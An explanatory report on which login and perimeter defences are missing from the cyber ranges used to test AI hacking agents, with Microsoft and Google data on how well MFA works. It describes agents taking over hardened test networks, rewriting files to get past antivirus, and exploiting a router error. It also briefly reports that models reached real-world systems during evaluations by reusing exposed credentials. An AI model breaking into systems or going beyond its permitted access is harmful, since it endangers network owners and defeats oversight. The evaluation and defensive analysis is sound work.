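# Authentication and perimeter controls missing from the networks used to test AI attackers

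## The controls, and why their absence from test networks matters

Governments, AI companies and independent laboratories measure how well language models can hack. One way is to put an AI agent, a language model that runs tools and commands in a loop to pursue a goal, inside an emulated company network called a cyber range. The testers then see how much of the network the agent can take over. Agents have quickly become good at this. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest range in every run they completed.

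Real companies often put obstacles between the internet and their internal machines, such as a filter in front of the website or a second proof of identity at login. Many test networks leave out some or all of these. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI concluded only that Anthropic's model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The missing controls affect both of those conditions, because they strengthen a network's defences and make access harder to gain.

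Some controls add friction, so an attack takes more time or resources. Others are hard barriers, which stop the attack unless the attacker obtains a secret or finds a flaw.

### From the internet to the central directory

Imagine an engineering firm with 2,000 staff, a public website, email and files in the cloud, and an office network of Windows machines. An attacker on the internet knows the firm's name and wants control of all of its systems.

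The website is the most exposed part because it answers requests from strangers. If its program has a flaw, a specially built request may run commands on the server. A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of the site and blocks requests that resemble attacks. The firm can also refuse or challenge traffic from internet addresses with a poor IP reputation, a score based on an address's past behaviour and its owner. The challenge is often a CAPTCHA, which uses a puzzle or a background check of the browser to try to tell people from programs.

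These website controls mostly slow attackers down. A request may not resemble any attack the filter recognises, addresses pass from one user to another, and programs can solve some puzzles. Still, each failed attempt gives the firm another chance to notice the attack. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a November 2026 article from a penetration-testing company, describes AI-driven tools that probe a site broadly and follow up every odd response, which tends to produce a lot of visible traffic. It adds that many security teams long ago stopped blocking noisy addresses because the addresses kept changing and innocent users often shared them. A company can therefore have address blocking available but hardly use it.

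If the attacker finds an exploitable flaw in the website, that route bypasses the login controls. If not, the attacker turns to the login page.

A password is a secret shared between a user and a service, and it doesn't identify the person who typed it. An attacker can steal a password, buy one from an old breach or guess it. Two controls restrict guessing. A rate limit caps the requests from one account, address or key in a given time, and account lockout temporarily blocks an account after a set number of failed logins. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out its password standard in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. NIST requires services to limit failed attempts and asks them to refuse common passwords. It wants the list of refused passwords to cover those an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit, and sees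 little benefit in making the list much longer.

Lockout counts failures per account, so an attacker can avoid it by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. If the firm locks an account after ten failures, an attacker who tries three passwords on each of 2,000 accounts gets 6,000 guesses without locking anyone out. If one employee in 500 has chosen one of those passwords, the attacker gets into four accounts. A rate limit per IP address would catch the guesses if they all came from one place, so the attacker has a reason to spread them over many addresses, which makes IP reputation matter again.

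A correct password may not be enough for an attacker to log in. In many companies, an identity provider such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta handles logins for all the organisation's applications, so the company can add further conditions in one place. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This can stop an attacker who has only the password. It is weaker against a fake login page, because a user who enters a password there may also enter the code, and the attacker can pass both to the real site before the code expires. Phishing-resistant MFA prevents this by using a passkey or security key cryptographically tied to the real site, so a fake site receives nothing useful to relay. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants software makers to turn MFA on by default. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which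 followed a trial attack on an infrastructure operator, also urges them to make MFA mandatory for privileged users, ideally in phishing-resistant form.

Conditional access also applies at login. Its rules allow, block or challenge each attempt based on the user, device, location and risk. For example, an accountant can log in from a company laptop in the usual city, but the rules may block an attempt with the same username, password and code from an unknown computer abroad.

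Neither control helps much with machine credentials, the keys, tokens and passwords that software uses. The program that backs up the firm's files every night cannot answer an MFA prompt, so the firm has to let it in without one. Anyone who finds the program's key in a forgotten script can often get in without a prompt too.

After a successful login, the service gives the user's browser a session token, which the browser sends with every request so that the user does not have to log in again on each page. An attacker who steals the token can act as the user without passing the password and MFA checks, unless the token is bound. Token binding ties the token to a key held on one device, so a stolen copy does not work elsewhere. It does not help if the attacker controls that device.

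A working account or a compromised server gives the attacker a foothold, which is access to one machine or account inside the network from which the attack can continue. Most ranges emulate the part of the attack that comes after this. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of hacking tests for AI agents, requires agents in its ranges to map the network, scan for weaknesses and exploit them, gain higher privileges on a machine (privilege escalation) and move from that machine to others (lateral movement).

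Attackers usually aim for Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory for networks of Windows machines. It holds the list of users, computers and groups, checks their logins and determines who can open what. The accounts and machines it governs form a domain, and a domain administrator can reset passwords and grant access throughout it. CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies maintain guidance on 17 common techniques for compromising Active Directory. *Active Directory Remains Focus for Attackers* (gHale, 2026), an article on that guidance, explains that taking over the directory often means taking over the whole enterprise, including its business applications.

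By this point the attacker has passed the website's defences. Lockout can still apply, because the directory also counts failed logins. MFA is less consistent inside the network, because the traditional methods Windows machines use to log in to one another have no built-in step for a second proof of identity. A company can still require one at chosen points, such as administrators' remote access.

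### Why range builders leave the controls out

The most obvious reason test networks lack these controls is that realistic ranges are hard to build. Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on AISI's ranges, described the difficulties in a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Earlier hacking tests were mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model looks for a hidden string on a vulnerable server. They need only a few software containers on a flat network, where every machine can see every other. A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, and clues in one place that help make sense of another. Ghanem pointed out that the people who can build such ranges are generally busy defending real networks, and he thought they probably should be. Zero Energy, the range that the OpenAI models beat in 2026, took five months to design, build and secure, according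 to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That figure gives a sense of the work involved in hardening a test network, though it covers the whole range and can't be broken down by control.

Account lockout and IP reputation scoring also make tests harder to repeat. Evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release, and Ghanem spoke of hundreds or thousands of automated runs. Each run should start from the same state, so an account locked in one has to be unlocked before the next. IP reputation is even harder to keep constant, because the scores depend on what other people have recently done with an address.

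Several of the controls also run off-site. Entra ID and Okta, for example, are online services that their vendors operate. AISI chose to run its ranges as virtual machines on its own servers, which Ghanem said gave it deep control over the network and a fairly safe place for unpatched software. To use the real services, a builder has to connect the range to the internet with an AI attacker inside it, and accept that the vendor may change the login rules between one model's test and the next. An imitation avoids both problems, but the test then measures only how well the attacker does against the imitation. A closed range also has no realistic internet addresses for the controls to score.

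Finally, many tests start after the break-in. AISI defines its ranges as attack chains that begin at the point of initial network access. When an audience member asked about tricking users into giving up their credentials, Ghanem said the ranges assumed initial access because there were many ways to get it. His team was interested in whether a model could turn that access into more. The ranges also didn't evaluate attacks through users once the model was inside. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but much of the protection from MFA and conditional access comes at initial access, which these ranges don't test.

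### What "missing" can mean

If the builder of a test network never installed a control, results from that network apply to companies that also lack it. Extending those results to other companies requires evidence from outside the test.

It can also be present but switched off. A builder might set up a login service that supports MFA and exempt the test accounts, or disable lockout so that one clumsy run does not freeze the range. The result reads the same as if the control were absent. The practical difference is large, however, because someone can switch the control on and repeat the test in an afternoon. (Reports on these tests also speak of "safeguards" being disabled. That refers to the model developer's own measures against misuse and has nothing to do with the network's defences.)

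A test can also begin behind the control. AISI's range The Last Ones gives the model network access at the start, so its results don't show whether MFA at the firm's perimeter would stop the model. Adding MFA there would not change the score, even if it would keep out an attacker starting from outside.

The chance of a complete intrusion is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over the network once inside. A test range that starts the attacker inside the network measures only the second. If that chance is 100% and entry controls hold the chance of getting in to 5%, the attacker succeeds against a given firm one time in twenty. An attacker who tries 20 such firms, with the same independent chance at each, has about a 64% chance of taking over at least one. Entry controls could therefore greatly reduce the risk to a single company but do much less to stop an attacker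 who will accept any target.

### One control, on and off

Testers can measure each control's effect by running the same model on the same network with the control off and with it on, and comparing how often the attack succeeds. If an agent takes over the network in 90% of runs with lockout off and 60% with it on, lockout lowers that agent's success rate on that network by 30 percentage points.

When the same model is tested with and without a control, the rest of the setup should stay the same too. TrustedSec distinguishes the model, which supplies the reasoning, from the framework, which supplies its tools and memory, and from the access that a particular deployment gives it. Changing any of these can change the outcome. The budget should also stay the same, because a control may make an attack take more hours and dollars before it lowers the success rate. A rate limit that makes an agent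 take four times as long has had an effect, even if the agent still succeeds in every run.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested a related question: how AI defenders affect an attacking agent. It first checked that the agent could compromise every host in a set of undefended practice networks. It then ran attacks on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders, and varied how the defenders worked. The same comparison with lockout or MFA in place of the defenders would measure how those controls affect an attack.

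Even in a clean comparison, the measured effect of a control depends on the rest of the network. Suppose an agent has two independent ways in, a website flaw that works 60% of the time and a guessed password that works 70% of the time. At least one works in 88% of runs. Adding MFA that completely blocks the password route lowers success only to 60%, a drop of 28 points. If the website had no such flaw, the same MFA would cut success from 70% to zero. A figure for MFA's effect therefore means little without a list of the other ways in.

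Small samples also make a control's effect hard to measure. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. If a control did nothing, comparing ten runs with it to ten without it would still produce a gap at least as wide as nine successes against six about three times in ten, by chance.

### Why monitoring is a separate question

Ranges also tend to lack people watching for intruders, which AISI lists among the main reasons its own ranges are easier than real networks. Their absence may well matter more than that of any single control. Ghanem said he would probably want to check a model's ability to avoid detection first. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations must include environments with active defenders, not just passive targets.

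A lockout rule blocks repeated password guesses no matter who is on shift, but a monitoring alert stops nothing until someone reads it, believes it and acts. Its value therefore depends on staffing, skill and the time of day, and adding monitoring to a test network means choosing a particular team of defenders. Evaluators often treat monitoring separately from other controls. When a CISA red team (staff who attack an organisation with its consent) tested a real organisation, it set out to compromise the domain, and varied its methods to draw the defenders' attention only after completing its initial objectives. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, also lists evasion as a separate category from network attack.

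The distinction isn't always clear. Conditional access can block a login because software rated it risky, without any person involved, and this report counts that as a control. Controls also help with detection, since an agent that keeps getting locked out produces a record of failed logins that anyone monitoring the network can see.

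## What the UK AI Security Institute's test networks include and leave out

AISI has reported in some detail on two emulated company networks. The Last Ones is small and has few defences. Zero Energy, whose first results AISI published in December 2026, has many more defences. Both mainly test attackers who are already inside the network.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model has access to the network from the start, and the builders left a weak route through it for the model to find.

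Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when it reached that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

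These ranges have no defensive tooling, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI later described the ranges as undefended. It has not detailed their individual login controls, so it is unclear whether, for instance, any account in The Last Ones locks after repeated failed logins.

A WAF, IP reputation blocking or conditional access at the perimeter would not affect the scores, because the model starts inside the perimeter. MFA on internal applications could have changed the scores, and so could lockout and rate limits if the models guessed passwords. Such an effect would be easy to see across the 32 steps. If a model could never get past or around an MFA prompt at step 12, its score could not rise above 11.

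### Zero Energy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models from one another, and it then built harder ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. This time the builders did not plant an attack route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) gives the aim as seeing whether a model could find and exploit a path by itself in a threat-modelled network. The builders of such a network work through how an attacker might proceed and design the network to resist it.

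*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's protections. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate systems, management, and research and development. A forest is a self-contained directory with its own administrators, so an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the others. The network also has single sign-on, which lets users access many applications through one login service. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, which keeps their passwords off the machines used to read email and open attachments. Machines sign or encrypt their traffic to one another, which makes it harder for an attacker on the network to alter messages or pass off another machine's login as their own. Endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks malicious programs, runs automatically.

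Several of these defences protect authentication on Zero Energy, though an ordinary user would hardly notice them. Signing protects logins between machines, where MFA usually doesn't apply, and the separate workstation guards the most valuable passwords against theft.

The model began each run on an attacker's machine that could reach the network, but it had no username or password for the network's domains. AISI told the model only its objective, which was to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a system stores in place of the password. Older Windows login methods accept the hash as proof of identity, so anyone who has it can act as the administrator.

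| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin reports that the fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that the model's success rate is clearly high, but they do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, are less conclusive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

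Irregular found a smaller gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, and neither solved any in the top class. The jump from no successes to eleven out of eleven on Zero Energy may have occurred because a model must complete every step of an attack chain to succeed. If a chain has ten steps and a model passes each one 60% of the time, it finishes in fewer than 1% of runs. At 98% per step, it finishes in about 82%. An added control is one more step. If the model gets past it half the time, the success rate halves, but if the model can switch to another route, the rate may not change.

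The Astra models got through by doing original security research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It suggests that the models relied mainly on flaws in software and protocols, which pose a different problem for defenders than guessed passwords do.

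OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber risk rating, Critical, if, given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets. AISI judged that the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. That judgment depends heavily on what "hardened" means, because a company can harden the inside of its network and its outer edge separately.

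### The limits that concern logins and the perimeter

Of the many limits AISI listed for its test, a misconfigured router matters most for the perimeter. AISI had meant the models to break into some external machines first and work inwards, but the router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the range. This gave them direct access from the attacker's machine to the protected internal services and the domain controllers that run Active Directory. They still had no credentials, but AISI conceded that they effectively began from a position of assumed compromise, as if someone had already broken in. The models might well have broken into the external machines anyway, but these runs don't show whether they would have. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

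Zero Energy also had no cloud identity provider. Everything ran on the fictional company's own machines, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. The results therefore don't show how the models would perform against conditional access or MFA rules set at such a provider.

The absence of a cloud identity provider made the models' task easier in some ways, but it also removed potential targets. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes what CISA's testers found at two real organisations. At one, the team recovered the credentials that synchronise the local directory with Microsoft's cloud, and found an application with broad permissions over email across the organisation. An MFA rule for staff would not have covered these machine credentials and software permissions.

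The range had no real users either, so nobody could fall for a fake login page, approve a login request that someone else had started, or reuse a password from an old breach. This ruled out many of the attacks that MFA is meant to stop, so the tests couldn't show whether MFA would stop them. A real company would give the models more ways in, but good login controls would block some of them.

AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a protected area of memory, because it did not work well with the range's nested virtual machines. Credential Guard stops an attacker who controls a machine from simply reading the secrets of other people who have logged in to it. A stolen secret often works as well as a password inside a Windows network, so turning the feature off left a gap in the authentication defences. The effect on the result is hard to guess. Credential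 Guard could have blocked some earlier steps but not the last one, because it doesn't protect the directory's database, which holds the hash the models were trying to get.

Internet access stayed off throughout, so IP reputation blocking would have had nothing to score.

The test networks also had no security team, human or AI, responding to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours would give a good team time to notice something, but when no one is watching the network, being slow doesn't make an attack less likely to succeed.

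AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 on a range whose software updates dated from before September. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, so even a gap of two or three months could leave out many fixes that would have made attacks on software flaws harder.

### The six controls across three sets of networks

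In June 2026 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released AgentCyberRange, an open collection of test systems that other laboratories can run. One part has 15 real web applications with a total of 110 vulnerabilities. The other has eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys outside the attack path (Liu, Dai and colleagues, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, 2026).

Some of the eight networks are actively defended. They may run antivirus software that blocks common attack code, or contain honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders. In selected networks, an AI agent acts as a defender and responds to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

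GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With concrete hints about the weaknesses, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. These scores are hard to compare with AISI's higher ones, because Liu and colleagues stopped each task after two hours and GPT-5.5 is older than any model AISI tested on Zero Energy.

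| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conditional access | Not stated | No cloud identity provider; local rules not stated | Not stated |
| Account lockout | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins in some networks |
| Rate limits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the simulated defender also reacts to noisy scans |
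| WAF | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| IP reputation blocking | Not stated | Not stated; no internet access | Not stated |
| Host defences | No defensive tooling | Endpoint protection; Credential Guard off | Antivirus in some networks |
| Response to alerts | None | None | Simulated defender in some networks |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Attacker's machine without credentials; router error exposed internal services | A web address, or the entry point of a network |
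| Result | 6 of 10 attempts (newer Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 16.1% of web tasks and 31.7% of network tasks (GPT-5.5) |

"Not stated" means that AISI's posts, the press accounts of its technical report, and the Fudan team's description of its design do not mention the control. The control may still have been there. Zorz makes clear that the list of Zero Energy's protections is incomplete, and a network with single sign-on has an obvious place to require MFA. But even a standard control may have been off. Active Directory, for example, does not lock accounts after failed logins until an administrator sets a limit. Security managers can't tell from these results whether their company's MFA would have made a difference, because it is unclear whether the models ever faced any.

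AgentCyberRange offers some evidence on how agents deal with automatic filters. When antivirus software removed a malicious file that an agent had planted on a server, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain its foothold. The Fudan team concluded that blocking known signatures is often not enough against such agents. A WAF that relies on known attack patterns may have the same weakness. The agents were also clumsy, repeatedly setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. The headline score doesn't isolate the effect of these defences, though, because it combines all eight networks and only four of them require agents to evade defences.

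One of the failed attacks shows why a login control can appear useless in a test. The intended path led through a company wiki. An agent had to take over the wiki's server, find login details for the company's code store, log in and study the source code for a new flaw. MFA on the code store could have blocked that path. But the agents took over the wiki and then failed to search it properly for passwords, so they never reached the code store's login. Adding MFA would have left their scores unchanged, although a stronger model that found the password would have faced the MFA check. The value of a control can therefore rise as models improve, and a test with weak agents may underestimate it. Few of the Fudan networks would reveal this effect, since only one of the eight lists credential reuse among its techniques.

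### Do the results overstate the danger?

The objection that the results overstate the danger to a well-protected company is plainly right for The Last Ones, and AISI never claimed otherwise. For Zero Energy, the objection is based mainly on the router error and the missing cloud login, along with the lack of anyone to respond to the attack.

Events outside these ranges give the objection some support. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). MFA seriously hinders attackers who rely on exposed passwords, at least when the passwords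 belong to people rather than programs.

But the Astra models seem to have worked differently. A model that can find new flaws in hardened internal services may also find them in a website or a remote-access gateway, and so bypass the login controls. Irregular's results make this plausible, because its challenges used real software and GPT-6 Astra solved a fair share of them.

There is a strong case that the hardening in Zero Energy failed against the best models. The network had separate forests, signed or encrypted traffic, a protected administrators' workstation and a design that outside experts had reviewed, yet the two Astra models solved all 23 completed runs. Many real networks probably have weaker internal defences. At the organisations CISA tested, the red team found readable passwords, excessive permissions and poor configuration, and identified no previously unknown software flaw.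 Real networks are also usually bigger and messier than Zero Energy, which gives an attacker more to sort through but more mistakes to exploit. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the results, treats progress in these models as changing the risk for all organisations and makes no exception for well-defended ones.

The claim that the hardening failed needs some qualification, because AISI has not reported running the Astra models on the same network without it. The hardening may have slowed them by many hours. It may also have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, although the older GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. But Zero Energy also lacked a planted route, so Sol's failure can't be attributed to the hardening alone.

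On balance, internal hardening of this quality should not reassure a company if a top model gets inside and nobody is monitoring the network. There is much less evidence about whether a model could get in, and Zero Energy provides none on whether MFA or conditional access would stop it at the perimeter.

Better models make entry controls more valuable. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a company's network. If the attacker's model takes over the network in 30% of attempts once inside, as Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones, the overall risk of a takeover is 3%. If the model always succeeds, the risk is 10%. A control that halves the chance of entry removes 1.5 percentage points of risk in the first case and 5 in the second.

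## Multi-factor authentication as measured on Microsoft and Google accounts

AISI's tests don't show how often MFA would keep an attacker out. Microsoft and Google can estimate this because they see what happens when attackers try stolen passwords on real accounts, and researchers at each company have published a study. The results differ by type of MFA and type of attacker, and much of the difference comes from how each method works.

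### What an attacker with the password still lacks

A one-time code shows that the person logging in has a particular phone. In the text-message version, the service texts a random code to the phone number on file, and the user types it in. An attacker who has only the password doesn't get the text, but can still ask the victim for the code or trick the phone company into moving the number to another phone. The attacker may have plenty of time to do this, because some text codes remain valid for hours or days, according to *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019).

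An authenticator app generates its codes without receiving any message. During setup, the service and the phone store the same secret key. At each login, both put the key and the current time, usually counted in 30-second steps, through the same one-way function and shorten the result to six digits. The service accepts the code if the two results match. An attacker without the key can't work it out from old codes. A blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so ten guesses before a lockout have about a one-in-100,000 chance. But a fake login page can still relay the current code.

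With a push prompt, the service asks the user to approve or reject the login on their phone. An attacker who has the password still needs that approval. The prompt often shows the device and location of the attempt, which can help the user notice a suspicious login. A hurried user may still approve it, so some services ask the user to enter a number shown on the login screen, which someone who didn't start the login normally can't see.

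Passkeys use a pair of keys. The user's device creates both, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the site. To log in:

1. The site sends a fresh random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is really on.
3. The user unlocks the device, which signs the number and address with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

With a passkey, the attacker lacks the private key, and the user has no code to give away. A fake site has a different address, so the device finds no passkey for it. A security key provides the same protection in a separate piece of hardware. Many sites accept a passkey instead of a password, so a stolen password is useless unless the site still accepts passwords as a fallback.

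None of these methods stops a thief who steals the session token after the login.

### Microsoft's 99% estimate

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied work accounts on Azure Active Directory, now called Entra ID, from 22 April to 22 September 2022. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes one of the authenticator apps in the study.

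Nobody has a full count of hijacked accounts. Victims may change their passwords without telling anyone, and Microsoft has too many accounts to check by hand. Specialists therefore reviewed the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity. Meyer and colleagues then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the hijackings the specialists had found. Epidemiologists use the same method for conditions that people under-report. If reviewers find 2.5% of cases, each case they find represents 40 actual cases.

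| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked accounts that reviewers found | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of hijackings found | 2.20–3.01% | 0.18–0.26% |
| Estimated total hijacked | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts hijacked | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. Much of it depends on the correction in the second row. The reviewers found about ten hijacked accounts without MFA for each one with it, and the correction raises this ratio to 119 to one. The ratio rises because the reviewers seem to have found a share of the MFA cases about twelve times as large as their share of the non-MFA cases, a difference Meyer and colleagues don't explain. If the two shares had been equal, the same counts would give a reduction of about 91%.

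The second part of the study better shows what happens once an attacker has a password. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and looked back over the 30 days before the leak came to light. In 7,861 cases, the account had MFA and an attacker had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, so about 113 succeeded. The study had no comparison group without MFA, so this figure is only the share of attacks blocked. It equals the reduction in risk only if every attack would otherwise have worked, which is a fair approximation when the attacker has the right password.

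App codes failed in 0.99% of cases, app notifications in 0.97% and text messages in 1.66%. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, but that figure compares failure rates, and text messages still stopped more than 98% of the attacks. They report no separate figure for passkeys or security keys.

### Google's results for three kinds of attacker

Doerfler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied attacks on Google accounts from February to May 2018. They examined login challenges, which Google shows when a login looks suspicious, such as one from a new country. Requiring a second proof of identity at every login would lock out too many real users. In an experiment that Google (2019) describes, 38% of users did not have access to their phones when challenged.

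The researchers matched Google's login records with evidence about known attackers. Their data covered 300,000 login challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to people or tools using phished passwords, and 453 to attackers targeting 214 specific accounts. The table shows the share of challenges that attackers failed.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
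| Authenticator app code | 100% | 94% (±7 points) | No figure |
| Push prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% (±25 points) | 100% (±28 points) | Stopped both attempts |
| Last login location | 100% (±28 points) | 10% | No figure |

The perfect scores for security keys come from very few attempts, as the margins show, but the way the keys work is a separate reason to expect a high rate. A second question is a poor substitute for a second device, as the last row shows, because a fake login page can ask for the victim's usual location along with the password, or the attacker can infer it from the victim's internet address.

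The 100% rates against bots need some caution too, because some bots only check whether a password works and leave when the challenge appears. The sample also includes only bots that Google's detector recognised, so cleverer ones may be missing.

Targeted attackers did better because they could spend more time on each victim and probably had better tools. For example, they can write a message about the victim's own work or pretend to be technical support. A text code gives the victim little reason to doubt such a story, whereas a push prompt shows where the login is coming from. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers talked half of the participants into handing over a text code. A better warning in the message cut that share to 8%.

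Targeted attackers can also try again. The successful ones in Google's sample faced between one and nine challenges, so the block rate for a single challenge overstates how safe an account is. If an attacker has a 24% chance of passing each text-message challenge, and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 56% chance of getting in. Google's system as a whole stopped 92% of attacks in the phishing sample, counted by account. That figure includes accounts with weak challenges and logins that triggered no challenge.

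### Who turns MFA on, and which break-ins anyone notices

Neither study assigned MFA at random. Administrators at Microsoft's customers decide who has to use it, and those who require it for everybody have probably also banned weak passwords and closed unused accounts, so some of the 99.22% reduction in risk may come from those measures. Selection could also make MFA look less effective than it is, because companies often require it first for administrators and executives, whose accounts attract the most determined attackers.

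The leaked-password sample mostly avoids this problem because every account in the 98.56% figure faced an attacker with the right password, so it is the better guide to what MFA adds at the login page. But the accounts weren't a random selection of companies, and attackers who buy or find leaked passwords may be less skilled than those who target a particular firm.

Both studies could also miss successful attacks. When an attacker passes a stolen code to the real site, the log shows a correct password and a correct code. A reviewer has less reason to suspect that login than one with only a password, so MFA failures may be harder to spot. Yet the correction in Microsoft's estimate implies that reviewers found a much larger share of the hijackings on accounts with MFA than on accounts without it. If they missed many of the hijackings with MFA, the true reduction is below 99.22%.

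Google's phishing and targeted samples depended on which attackers its researchers already knew about, so the results omit attackers who left no trace in the researchers' sources.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Microsoft (2025) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that password spraying and other guessing made up more than 97% of attacks on identities, based on its alerts from April to June 2025. Token theft by malware made up 2.4%, relay phishing 0.24% and attacks on MFA itself 0.003%.

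These percentages count all attacks, including password guesses, most of which fail. Once MFA stops nearly all the successful guesses, the rarer methods can account for most of the accounts that are still compromised. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) recommends phishing-resistant MFA in particular and says MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. The mix of attacks makes such a high figure easy to reach, since a control that stopped only password guessing would already block 97% of them.

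The same *Digital Defense Report* analyses a password spray against 12.2 million accounts. The attacker had the right password but failed at MFA in only 1.5% of the login attempts. Microsoft, which sells MFA, takes this as a sign that few of the accounts used it. The figure could also be low because the attackers rarely had the right password. Telling these explanations apart requires the number of attempts that had the right password and met no MFA, which Microsoft doesn't report alongside the 1.5%.

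Data on access brokers, criminals who break into companies and sell the access, better indicates how much MFA could matter for a whole intrusion. The report uses figures from Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, which identified 368 access brokers in a year. Attacks on credentials accounted for 80% of their break-ins and software flaws for 17%. MFA could have affected many of the credential attacks, but the figures don't show how many of the accounts already had it or how many of the credentials belonged to software.

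In *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, Liu (2025) found that the share of workforce users with phishing-resistant methods at customers of Okta, a Microsoft competitor, rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in the year to January 2025. Most of the growth was in Okta's own product, FastPass, which rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. The report also ranks login methods by security and places FastPass near the top. But the ranking uses measures such as how often logins fail, weighted by a poll of 81 practitioners, and leaves out data from confirmed attacks, so it can't confirm or correct the block rates from Microsoft and Google.

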